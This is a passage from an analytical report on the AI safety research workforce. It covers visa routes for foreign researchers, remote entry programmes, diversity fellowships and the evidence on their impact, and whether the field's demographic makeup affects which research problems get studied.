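Labs can also avoid the fee by hiring people for their London offices. After a year there, an employee with specialised knowledge may qualify for an intra-company transfer visa to the United States, which has no lottery. A non-profit whose only office is in Berkeley can't offer this. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the employers that have moved to expand in India as American rules tighten. An engineer in Bangalore may therefore find it easier to join a large company there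 than a small safety group in California.

Exemption from the cap partly makes up for these disadvantages, because a research non-profit can offer a job in September that starts as soon as USCIS approves the petition. A lab that relies on the lottery has to wait for the spring draw, and then until October for the job to start. But states can still restrict exempt employers. In January 2026 the governor of Texas barred public universities from sponsoring new H-1B workers without written permission from a state commission, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That is a drawback for Austin, one of the cities that *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes.

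The H-1B also ties a worker to an employer. Someone who resigns has normally had up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Gulf News has reported that a plan to scrap this grace period cleared a key government review. Without the grace period, a researcher on an H-1B would have much more to lose than an American colleague by resigning over a lab's conduct, even in a region with many other employers.

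### From a fellowship to a job

Suppose an engineer in Bangalore wins a place on a fellowship in Berkeley that runs from June to August. She would probably need a J-1 exchange visa, because the H-1B suits jobs better than short fellowships. An organisation approved by the State Department must sponsor her, and she must attend an interview at a US consulate. The government fees are a few hundred dollars, but she could lose her place if the interview is too late.

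Depending on their country, field and funding, some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or permanent residence. A researcher offered a J-1 fellowship should check whether this rule applies before accepting, because it could delay a later job far more than the H-1B lottery would.

In September a Berkeley start-up offers her a permanent job. The next lottery is in March, so she could start that October, 13 months after the offer. If her J-1 runs out and she goes home to wait, she would become a hire from abroad, and the start-up would owe the original $100,000 fee if the courts restored it. A university or exempt research non-profit could file for her in September, while she was still in the country.

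She might also consider the O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability. It has no annual cap or lottery, and the $100,000 fee doesn't apply to it. Applicants without a major international prize usually have to provide at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as awards, important original work, experience judging others' research, or high pay. A researcher with several well-cited papers may qualify, but someone whose only safety experience is a three-month fellowship probably won't.

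Britain offers two main routes to a permanent job. The Global Talent visa is for leaders in research or digital technology and for people who show exceptional promise, so researchers can qualify earlier in their careers than they can for the O-1. Most applicants need an endorsement from an approved body. They don't need a job offer, and they can change employers or work for themselves, which is valuable in a field with many short grants and fellowships. In 2025 the visa cost £766 plus a health charge of £1,035 a year, a total of £5,941 for five years. Researchers usually pay this themselves unless an employer or funder helps.

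The Skilled Worker visa requires a job with an employer that holds a sponsor licence. In 2025 the usual minimum salary was £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever was higher, with lower limits for some people early in their careers. The engineers' salaries at the AI Security Institute and the labs easily exceed that minimum. A new non-profit might pay enough but have no licence. A short fellowship in Britain would normally require a different visa, so the engineer might have to apply twice there as well.

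An engineer from Nairobi would have much the same choices. For both people, the two British visas cost far less than an H-1B with the $100,000 fee, and neither visa involves a lottery. But London has fewer non-profits to work for, although the American labs are creating more jobs as they expand there.

China is also trying to attract foreign scientists. Its K visa lets science and technology graduates move there without a job offer, according to a Politico report that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. A safety researcher who moved there would still have to find a salary, and China has very little funding for independent safety research.

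### Nationality and security clearance

A work visa doesn't make someone eligible for every AI safety job. Government institutes handle classified information, and the United States generally reserves federal staff jobs and security clearances for its citizens. An engineer from Bangalore could work at a Berkeley non-profit for years and still be ineligible for a job at the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute.

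The AI Security Institute's advert for a director was open to Commonwealth citizens, including Indians and Kenyans, but did not list Americans. Length of residence may be a bigger obstacle than nationality. Britain normally expects about five years' residence for the clearance that gives regular access to secret material, and ten for the highest level. A newcomer may therefore get a job at the institute but be unable to join some of its work on weapons or cyberattacks.

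Frontier labs can hire foreigners more freely, but governments restrict who can do some of their work too. Classified government projects require staff with security clearances. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. This rule matters most to researchers from countries under strict controls, such as China.

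These limits affect what foreign researchers can study as well as where they can work. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon are often sensitive, but research on the internal computations of open models rarely is. A foreign newcomer who wants to keep her options open therefore has a practical reason to study model internals.

### Entering from home

An online course is the easiest way to start without a visa. BlueDot Impact's students read set texts and discuss them in small groups on video calls. People who take courses like this learn the field's vocabulary and main arguments and find out whether the subject interests them, but they don't usually produce new research.

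Hackathons give newcomers a first chance to do AI safety research. Apart Research, whose own staff are mostly remote, runs weekend research events that people can join online or at local sites. Teams choose a problem, do a small project and submit a short report. Apart then helps some promising teams develop their projects into papers. An engineer with a full-time job can easily spare a weekend, but that is too short for most serious experiments.

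Part-time research programmes take more time than a weekend event but less than a full-time fellowship. In AI Safety Camp and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), newcomers work remotely for about three months on projects led by more experienced people. Participants can keep a job or continue a degree. They may also finish with a paper and a reference, which help more in later applications than a certificate does.

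MATS's records support this. A reference from inside the field helped applicants, while the number of kinds of safety activity they had tried hardly mattered. A remote newcomer would therefore probably do better to spend six months on one supervised project than to take many courses. The number of activities is a crude measure, however, because a strong research programme and a weak one count equally.

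### A career at home or a ticket abroad

Remote programmes can easily overstate their results. Suppose 1,000 people start an online course, 600 finish it, and 30 later find safety jobs, 24 of them after moving to Berkeley or London. The organiser could report that 5% of graduates found safety jobs, but only six people, or 0.6% of those who started, would have found one without moving. A list of participants' countries would be even less informative, since a course can attract people from 50 countries while its graduates find jobs in only two.

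Gathoni Ireri of ILINA found research work in Africa, while some of the people AI Safety South Africa helped went to organisations based in the main hubs.

Some AI safety jobs are remote. If all of Apart's 30 FTEs worked remotely, they would make up 5% of McAleese's technical total. Other organisations also employ people in distant cities, including some who work from the London office LISA, so the remote share is probably higher. But most of the large employers on the list have offices in the Bay Area or Britain, and Apart alone can't hire everyone who completes an online programme.

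On this evidence, remote programmes are a good way to start but rarely lead to a lasting job at home. Most of their successful graduates will probably have to move, find a university post or raise their own funding. The problem is mainly the job market, so better courses won't fix it.

Researchers who move abroad can still help their home country if they later return or supervise others remotely. But their moving does little to give that country safety experts of its own, which is the aim of many local groups.

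### What remote workers miss

Access to unreleased models is the hardest thing to give remote researchers. A lab that worries about theft has good reason to limit who can examine a model's internal workings, and from where. Remote researchers can study open models and query commercial ones, but they can't easily check a model for problems before it is released.

Mentors can work remotely, as all the named mentors of the Cape Town fellowship did, but time zones make this harder. In summer, nine to five in Berkeley is 7 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Nairobi and 9.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m. in Bangalore. London's working day starts at 11 a.m. in Nairobi and 1.30 p.m. in Bangalore. A mentor in London can therefore answer a question the same afternoon, while one in Berkeley may not reply until the next day, and such delays accumulate over a three-month project.

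Informal contact is even harder to replace. Someone at Constellation may hear over lunch that an experiment has failed, that a team is about to hire, or that a funder has lost interest in a topic. Remote workers tend to learn this news later, if at all. Spending a few weeks in a hub each year could provide some of this contact and costs much less than moving, but even a short visit may require a visa.

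A Berkeley non-profit doesn't need an American visa for someone who works entirely in Kenya, so it avoids the lottery and the fee. But it has to follow Kenyan tax and employment law, hire the person as a contractor, or pay another company to act as the legal employer. Contractors often lack paid leave, a pension and job security, so for a researcher with a family, contract work may be no more practical than moving to California.

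## Programmes to widen participation

Some organisations try to widen participation by training people from underrepresented groups or by running programmes far from the main hubs. The table lists four with a public record. A dash marks an unknown figure.

| Programme | Open to | Participants | Known money | Latest known round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Women and people of other marginalised genders | 13 fellows in the first round | – | Autumn 2025 |
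| Magnify Mentoring | Mainly women, non-binary and trans people | 203 mentees in 2024–25 | $320,000 over two years from one funder | Spring 2026 |
| BASE | Black researchers, students and professionals | 20 fellows in the first cohort | About $15,000 raised in 12 months | Autumn 2026 |
| Condor Camp South Africa | Students | 24 in November 2024 | Budget of about $70,000 | November 2024 |

### Mentoring for women

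Athena (2023) aimed to bring more women into technical safety research. Applicants needed some research or technical work experience, and the founder, Claire Short, and another safety researcher interviewed them. The first round began with a week in Oxford, with financial aid for people who couldn't afford the journey. Two months of remote mentoring followed.

Little is known about what happened to the fellows. In Manifund's *Athena 2.0*, an appeal for a second round, Short wrote that some had gone on to MATS and other programmes, but didn't say how many. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked for evidence that they wouldn't have got in without Athena. Short had not asked participants this directly, but 10 of the 12 who answered the closest question believed Athena would give them advantages they couldn't find elsewhere. They could believe this even if the programme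 changed nobody's career.

At the time of the appeal, no funder had agreed to pay for the second round planned for early 2025. Athena later advertised ten weeks of remote mentoring in *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)*. It is unclear whether Athena ran a round in 2026.

Magnify is older, larger and much less specialised. It began in 2019 as WANBAM, a mentoring network for women, trans and non-binary people interested in effective altruism, and mentored over 300 people within about two years. Volunteer mentors talk to each mentee for 60 to 90 minutes a month over six months. Magnify covers every kind of career meant to do a lot of good, and its published figures don't show how many mentees want to work on AI safety.

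Its director reported the latest results in a forum post, *Magnify Mentoring* (KMF, 2025). Mentees who answered a survey reported 24 changes of plan and 10 cases of faster progress. The 24 changes would be 12% of all 203 mentees, but the post doesn't give the number who replied. Mentees rate the programme about 9 out of 10, as they have since the early rounds.

The grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Magnify Mentoring General Support* would come to about $800 per mentee if Magnify mentored 200 people a year and had no other income. In July 2025, Magnify also invited people of all genders from poorer countries, low-income households and under-represented ethnic groups. Few programmes in the field select participants by household income.

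### Training for Black researchers

Lawrence Wagner, a former research manager at MATS, founded Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) in late 2025. In its first appeal on Manifund, BASE sought $350,950 for six months, enough to pay three staff and give 30 fellows $4,800 each. Fellows would train for four weeks and then spend eight on a research project with a mentor. More than 400 people had already filled in a form to express interest.

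According to Manifund's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, donors gave BASE about $15,000 in 12 months, $10,000 of it from Ryan Kidd of MATS. In its first pitch, BASE had said it would need at least $260,000 to run even a smaller fellowship, but it trained 20 fellows anyway. Either staff and mentors gave a great deal of unpaid time, or the fellowship offered much less than planned.

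In 2026 BASE began teaching the ARENA engineering curriculum online at weekends, so that participants could keep their jobs. It is now seeking $50,000 to train 40 people, some of them partly in person at FAR Labs. Stipends would average $220 each, which might cover a participant's internet bill but wouldn't replace lost wages. Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026) advertised another round of BASE's remote, part-time fellowship.

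Before its first cohort began, BASE set targets for at least 80% of fellows to finish, 70% to complete a project and publish something about it, and 60% to move on to another fellowship, a job or a similar opportunity. Its later appeal gives the number trained but not the results against these targets.

### Programmes in South Africa

Condor Camp South Africa was a week-long residential camp for students, meant to start local AI safety work and connect it with a similar community in South America. Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp* gives a planned cost of about $70,000, or about $2,900 for each of the 24 people who eventually came.

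The organisers' report on Manifund gives results as percentages of a small group. Eight participants, a third of the total, applied for entry-level fellowships. All passed the first screening and two reached later stages. Six people founded AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch, and two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI Security Institute. The new groups will be the most durable result if they survive after their founders graduate.

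The cooperative AI fellowship, by contrast, brought an international group to Cape Town. It had secured money for only six of its ten fellows when it appealed for donations. It planned to spend 5% of its budget, about $1,000 per fellow, on travel. The research group PIBBSS (2026) is running another fully funded fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, for people who apply ideas from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology to AI safety. Neither fellowship reserves its places for Africans.

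### Would they have got there anyway?

None of the four programmes' accounts described here compares participants with similar people who didn't take part, so a woman who finds a safety job after Athena might have found it anyway. Thomas-Walters audited 17 of the field's programmes, including bigger ones such as MATS, BlueDot Impact and Astra, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. BASE, which wasn't in the audit, did set its measures in advance, though it has much less money than some of the audited organisations.

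In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined over 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. This doesn't show whether the fellowships brought people into the field, because the figure would be just as high if they picked people who were already entering it.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the last applicants a programme accepted with the first ones it turned down. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 80 or more. Applicants who score 79 and 81 are probably much alike, but only those with 81 get the training. If 70% of those just above the line work in safety 18 months later, and 50% of those just below it do, the fellowship raised the chance of working in safety by about 20 percentage points for applicants near the line. A full analysis, called a regression discontinuity design,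 fits a trend to the outcomes on each side and measures the jump at 80.

The method relies on scores that are too imprecise to separate people near the cutoff. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers on a ten-point scale and later rated them again. The average rating hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. A selector can therefore infer very little from a half-point gap between two applicants.

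Small programmes can't do this alone. Even a simple comparison needs about 93 people in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 70% reliably. To reach that number, Athena would have to run more than seven cohorts of 13 fellows, and BASE nearly five cohorts of 20. They would have to pool their records with other programmes and ask applicants for permission to use those records.

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into safety work sooner, so asking whether they would have got there eventually misses much of its value. But the same comparison could measure speed by recording how long each group took to find a first job. A better objection is that the comparison covers only applicants near the admission cutoff, while a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's benefit. Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, which would make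 the one that rejected them look less useful than it is.

The audit raises the further problem that a fellow who gets a job adds nothing to the field's capacity if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. This matters less for a programme like Athena than for MATS, because Athena aimed partly to change the field's makeup, which still happens when a woman takes a job that would have gone to an equally able man.

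AI Safety Camp paid an outside group, Arb Research, to produce *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. Arb surveyed participants, traced the careers of 101 of them, and judged whether those who became more active in safety research would have done so without the camp. It concluded that the camp plausibly turned 5–10% of participants into safety researchers. This estimate is far more modest than most programmes' claims, but it still rests on Arb's judgement because there was no comparison group.

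Since the audit appeared, ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, has published its own impact assessment and said it will try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Stronger evidence from other fields

Some technical fields have run randomised tests of mentoring for women. The American Economic Association had more applicants than places at a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors, so it held a lottery. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that women who won a place were more likely than those who didn't to stay in academia and to get tenure at a highly ranked university. Because chance decided who took part, the difference can't be explained by the workshop selecting more ambitious or talented women.

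Dennehy and Dasgupta (2017) randomly assigned 150 women starting engineering degrees a female mentor, a male mentor or no mentor. Female mentors helped the students keep their confidence and stay in engineering, while male mentors didn't have this effect. If the result carries over to AI safety, Athena would need female mentors. It could easily recruit mentors from the whole field, but would soon run short of women because most senior researchers are men.

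Both trials studied women who had already chosen the subject, so they support mentoring as a way to keep women in AI safety but are weaker evidence that it would attract new ones. At MATS, the gender gap exists mainly because few women apply. Athena's first round had 13 fellows, while 430 women applied to MATS's summer 2026 cohort. If all 13 had applied to MATS and passed at the usual rate for women, one would have got in. A programme of that size can change a few careers but is too small to shift the field's gender ratio.

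### Distraction, standards and stigma

Efforts to diversify the field spend little money, though some people who worry about AI risk think they take time and money from more urgent work. Thomas-Walters puts total spending on AI safety talent programmes at $70 million or more, and BASE's latest funding request is less than a thousandth of that. Senior researchers' time is scarcer than money, but Athena's weekly one-hour meetings took only about 100 hours of it in the first round.

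A commenter on *Announcing Athena* replied that "we need everyone we can get". If able women stay away because they feel unwelcome, the field loses researchers, whatever one thinks of diversity for its own sake. The argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, over three times the number of technical FTEs on McAleese's list. Żurek thinks the field is instead short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If so, a programme that helped mid-career women become mentors would do more good than another programme for beginners.

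Another commenter examined the research Athena had cited in its support and found it very weak. One study of a women-only software project had seven participants, another of a women's science programme had 74, and neither had a control group. The criticism is fair, and the trials in economics and engineering would have supported Athena's case better. The commenter would have accepted the more modest argument that some women prefer women-only programmes and that offering one helps to recruit them.

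The worry about lower standards applies most to programmes that reserve jobs or final places for a group. Athena, Magnify and BASE offer training or advice, and their alumni then compete with everyone else. A weak course could still waste its participants' time, and BASE listed work below the field's usual standard among its main risks. Condor's eight applicants all passed a first screening, which is mildly encouraging. Nobody has published how alumni of these programmes perform in safety jobs compared with their colleagues, so there is no direct evidence on whether the programmes lower standards.

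Better evidence that preferential treatment can carry a stigma comes from outside AI safety. In experiments by Heilman, Block and Lucas (1992), people judged a new employee less competent when they believed that affirmative action had played a part in the hiring. Mentoring may not have this effect, since the experiments concerned hiring and a Magnify mentee does not have to tell an employer about the mentoring. The risk is greater for a fellowship that is open only to Black researchers and appears on a CV.

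### American law since 2025

The legality of programmes limited by race was already uncertain in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, from running a contest for $20,000 grants that was open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably broke an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts, and the fund closed it.

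The Trump administration has increased the pressure on diversity programmes. A January 2025 executive order requires federal contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and a false certification can bring heavy penalties. In March 2025 the federal employment regulator warned employers against limiting internships, fellowships or mentoring to one race or sex. That July the Justice Department told recipients of federal money that targeting a region mainly for its racial makeup could also be unlawful. The National Science Foundation has cancelled many diversity-related grants, and Google has dropped its hiring targets for under-represented groups.

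Of the safety programmes, BASE probably faces the greatest legal risk, because a fellowship that pays people for research looks much like a contract, and the 1866 law applies even to groups that receive no federal money. That law doesn't cover sex, so a women-only programme can't be challenged under it, but may be under other laws if an employer or a federally funded university runs it. Athena held its first retreat in Britain, where the law allows some proportionate measures to help under-represented groups.

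It is hard to tell how much the new policies have affected safety programmes. BASE was still inviting Black applicants in May 2026, and Athena's known difficulty was money. But a university or a lab with government contracts now has good reason not to sponsor either programme, and an organiser would seldom hear why a possible partner stayed away. BASE could reduce its legal risk by opening its courses to everyone and advertising them mainly through Black student and professional groups, though some places would go to people it wasn't set up to help.

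## Whether composition affects which problems are studied

Fairness is one reason to want a more varied field. Critics of AI safety also argue that different people would study different problems, so a narrow membership leaves some dangers with no one working on them.

The field's composition affects which problems are studied if replacing half of its researchers with equally able people who differ from them in gender, nationality, first language or academic training would change the mix of research topics. The comparison assumes that funders would still offer the same grants, employers would want the same work, and AI models would have the same flaws.

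The effects of funding, institutional remits and available technology can easily be mistaken for effects of the field's composition. A few funders pay for much of the organised field, and a donor who funds only interpretability will get interpretability research regardless of who does it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests other organisations' models because that is its job, whoever works there. Some topics also depend on the state of the technology, since nobody could study how users get past chatbots' safeguards until chatbots had safeguards.

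A training programme can change what its fellows study without changing who applies. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to support governance mentors and to reduce what *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* called "such a large interpretability dominance", both of which it could do by choosing different mentors.

### The critics' case

The idea that people's backgrounds affect their research has a basis in feminist sociology, which holds that someone's position in society influences what they notice and consider urgent. For example, a Yoruba speaker is more likely than a monolingual colleague in Berkeley to notice that a model behaves badly in Yoruba. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used this theory to predict that researchers from marginalised groups would have different priorities.

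Gebru applied a similar idea to AI in 2022. She described effective altruists as a mostly white and male group centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley, and blamed them for a race to build harmful systems. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres tried to explain why so many companies want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They introduce their answer on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

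According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* examines the writings of leading figures in AGI, press investigations into the field's finances, and histories of eugenics. It concludes that seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, have common roots in eugenics and share a preoccupation with intelligence. It also says that current and former billionaires have given these movements tens of billions of dollars.

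Gebru and Torres think this ideology makes AI less safe. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything. Talk of extinction also lets a company call itself a safety organisation while its products harm people.

Their explanation depends more on beliefs and money than on demographics. If they are right, a donor who wanted research on extinction could pay people in Nairobi to do it, and the agenda would stay the same. They propose building systems with a clear and limited purpose, which a more varied workforce wouldn't necessarily choose to do.

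Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a narrower argument in the journal *Science* in 2023, calling for more "sociotechnical" research. Such research treats an AI system as one part of a larger system of people and institutions. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the article as a case against a purely technical approach.

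If a clinic uses a chatbot to advise patients, engineers can measure how often the advice is wrong. Someone also has to find out whether nurses correct the errors, and what patients do with the advice when the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. This requires interviews and fieldwork, which few computer scientists learn to do.

On Lazar and Nelson's argument, composition can affect which problems are studied because people tend to choose problems that their training equips them to solve. Transformer points out that neuroscientists and psychologists helped create the earliest neural networks, before machine learning was its own field. Safety researchers who come almost entirely from computer science, physics and mathematics may be missing similarly valuable ideas from other disciplines.

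Existing members can also learn new methods or find new co-authors. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a two-day meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and ethics in AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). If such meetings lead to joint projects, the field's topics could change without much change in its membership.

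### Replies to the critics

Some people oppose any widening of the definition of safety. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who finds it absurd to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as diversity in AI-generated pictures. Solana is right that these are different problems, but Lazar and Nelson's argument applies to catastrophes too. Engineers can't find out by examining a profitable model whether a lab's managers would shut it down if it began to deceive them, because that depends on people and incentives.

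In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, such as that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, but objects that Torres treats them as followers of a single ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives that AI could have saved. Gebru and Torres put both in the same group, so membership is a poor guide to what a person wants done about AI.

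Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who think AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. If Brennan is right, newcomers from any background who accept that AI might be this dangerous will work on the same problem as existing researchers.

This reply is valid but incomplete, because the field selects people partly for views they already hold. MATS, for example, accepted applicants who shared its ranking of AI risks far more often than those who didn't. The field could therefore become much more varied in gender and nationality without becoming more varied in opinion.

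The problems a field studies can also affect who joins it. A field that studies human extinction will attract people who fear extinction, so its members would differ from other AI researchers even if their backgrounds had no effect on which problems the field studied.

### Languages

Language is a promising test because it affects what a person can study. Someone who speaks no Swahili can't easily judge whether a model's answer in Swahili is dangerous. A paper also usually makes clear which languages it covers, so researchers can measure finished work instead of asking people about their intentions.

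*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety that appeared between 2020 and 2024 at the main language-processing conferences and their workshops. Most of the work centred on English, and the gap between English and other languages was growing. Even languages with plenty of training text received little attention. This neglect matters in practice because models' safeguards have been weaker in some languages than in English.

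The wider research community includes many people who speak languages other than English. Nearly half of the machine learning researchers in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues came from Asia, and many of them presumably grew up speaking Chinese, Hindi, Korean or another Asian language. If composition alone determined which problems are studied, English would be less dominant.

Incentives are a better explanation. A doctoral student in Seoul who wants a paper accepted has good reason to use English tests, because reviewers know them and the results can be compared with other researchers' results. A Korean test takes extra work to write and may interest fewer readers. That work requires Korean speakers, but having them in the field doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it.

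Yong and colleagues reviewed papers by language but did not establish who wrote the non-English ones. Counting papers by employer would be a poor guide. Yong works at Brown University in the United States, so Yong's research on the language gap would count as American, whatever languages Yong speaks. The review also covers a single family of conferences, so it leaves out safety papers at the big machine learning conferences and research published only in Chinese.

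Work on other languages has continued since 2024. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) lists several new sets of multilingual safety tests and new methods for making a model's safeguards work across languages. It also criticises existing tests for checking only whether a model refuses a request. A model can fail in other ways, for example by going along with a user's dangerous assumption.

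How people make these tests may matter as much as how many they make. A team can translate an English test into Swahili to check whether a model still refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but translation won't produce a question about a slur or an election rumour that exists only in Swahili. A Swahili speaker would have to think of it, so the critics are right on this point that composition matters.

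National AI safety institutes, whose network includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, have jointly tested models in several languages. Few safety organisations in Berkeley have made such tests a priority. This contrast gives the critics only limited support, because the institutes' staff differ from those of Berkeley's non-profits in their employer as well as their languages. A government has to protect people who use AI in its national language, so it would want these tests even if it had to hire foreigners to run them.

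### What men and women want to study

MATS compared the research interests of 719 people who applied to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes and stated their gender. Men were more likely than women to choose mechanistic interpretability, which had the strongest skew towards men of any topic. AI governance had the strongest skew towards women, who were also more likely than men to choose cooperative AI, the subject of the Cape Town fellowship.

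MATS suspects that academic background explains part of this. Software engineering and physics, which are mostly male, lead naturally to interpretability, while the humanities, where women make up about 60%, lead more naturally to governance. If female and male physicists choose interpretability equally often, recruiting more female physicists won't change which problems the field studies, but recruiting more historians of either sex might.

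If about a quarter of the 719 applicants were women, roughly the share in MATS's other records from that time, then about 180 women and 540 men applied. For a topic that a fifth of applicants choose, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between men and women, so small differences in these data deserve little weight.

Even if men and women differ in their interests, changing the field's composition may not change what it studies much. Suppose 50% of men and 35% of women want to study interpretability. In a field that is one-quarter women, about 46% of people would want to study it. If women's share doubled to half, that figure would fall by less than four points, to 42.5%.

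A small topic could gain more. If 5% of men and 15% of women wanted to study cooperative AI, the same change would raise its share of the field from 7.5% to 10%, a third more people. A better gender balance would then show most clearly in neglected subjects, where a few extra researchers can make a difference.

These calculations assume that people end up studying what they say they want to study, which is doubtful. Choosing a topic on an application form doesn't commit applicants to it, and they may choose the topics they think will improve their chances. Most applicants are rejected. Those who get in join a stream whose mentor largely sets the topic, and afterwards they take whichever jobs are available. A woman who applied to study cooperative AI may be testing models for hacking ability two years later because METR had a vacancy.

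The priorities of MATS applicants and mentors also suggest that gender has a limited effect. In summer 2024, applicants and prospective mentors both favoured research to understand existing models, such as interpretability and evaluations, over work on controlling AI, and both put theory last. Women made up a much smaller share of MATS's mentors than of its applicants, so the two groups' priorities should have differed more if gender had a strong effect. But applicants may have picked up their preferences from the mentors' papers and forum posts.

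In AE Studio's 2024 survey of alignment researchers, posted on LessWrong, Berg and colleagues found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. Women were also more likely to want the field to draw on more disciplines, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering.

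Berg and colleagues call these differences meaningful and suggest recruiting more women. But only about a dozen of the roughly 125 respondents were women. If six of twelve women agree with a statement, the share among all women in the field could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Berg and colleagues also describe the survey as exploratory, and it covered personality, moral values and many questions about alignment. With so many possible comparisons between men and women, a few notable differences would probably appear by chance.

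Men and women may also agree more than the comparison suggests. Over 55% of all respondents wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary. Since 84% of respondents were men, at least 46% of the men must have agreed, even if every other respondent did too. But respondents expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea. If researchers underestimate their colleagues' interest in other disciplines, the field could draw more on those disciplines without changing its gender balance.

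### What thousands of AI researchers worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had a far larger sample. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of recent papers and preprints on AI, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and respondents answered in their own words. The research team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows the four most common worries and three others that matter for a comparison with AI safety.

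| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

AI researchers and AI safety researchers have more in common than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest. Their paper emphasises that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, and presents this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on it. Adding the answers on alignment and control, very advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would raise the share to up to 12%, or less if some answers fall into more than one category. Malicious use also includes problems that safety researchers study, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

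Karanam, who did most of the sorting for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, acknowledges that personal judgement influenced the categories. Asking for a single worry also leaves out researchers' other worries. A researcher who thought AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The answers also date from 2024, when models were far less capable than they are now.

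Bias, one of the central subjects of AI ethics, came up in only 4.5% of answers, so the survey doesn't show that most AI researchers share that field's priorities either.

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, at 8% compared with 4%. If women and men answered this question at the same rate, about 54 of 670 women and 120 of 3,000 men named bias, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Women also agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. These results support the prediction from feminist sociology, but the gap has only a small effect on the overall share naming bias. If half the respondents had been women, instead of 18%, about 6% would have named it.

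Beliefs about the technology made a bigger difference. Half of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. This fits Brennan's view that people's priorities depend on what they think will happen. The type of employer seems to matter less, because Karanam found that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

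The survey provides very little evidence about regional differences. O'Donovan and colleagues report only one geographical comparison, between researchers in Britain and everyone else, and found no substantial difference. Yet 714 respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, enough to detect a gap as large as the one between men and women on bias. About 60% of them were in China or India, so separate results for Africa or Latin America would be less reliable. The survey was also only in English and went to people who had published in English, which could make researchers in different countries look more alike than they are.

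Nobody has asked safety researchers the same question in a survey, but their views differ from those of AI researchers in general. More than 60% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. In the University College London survey, 87% of AI researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Someone could hold both opinions, but support for a pause or dramatic slowdown is much more common among people who fear a catastrophe.

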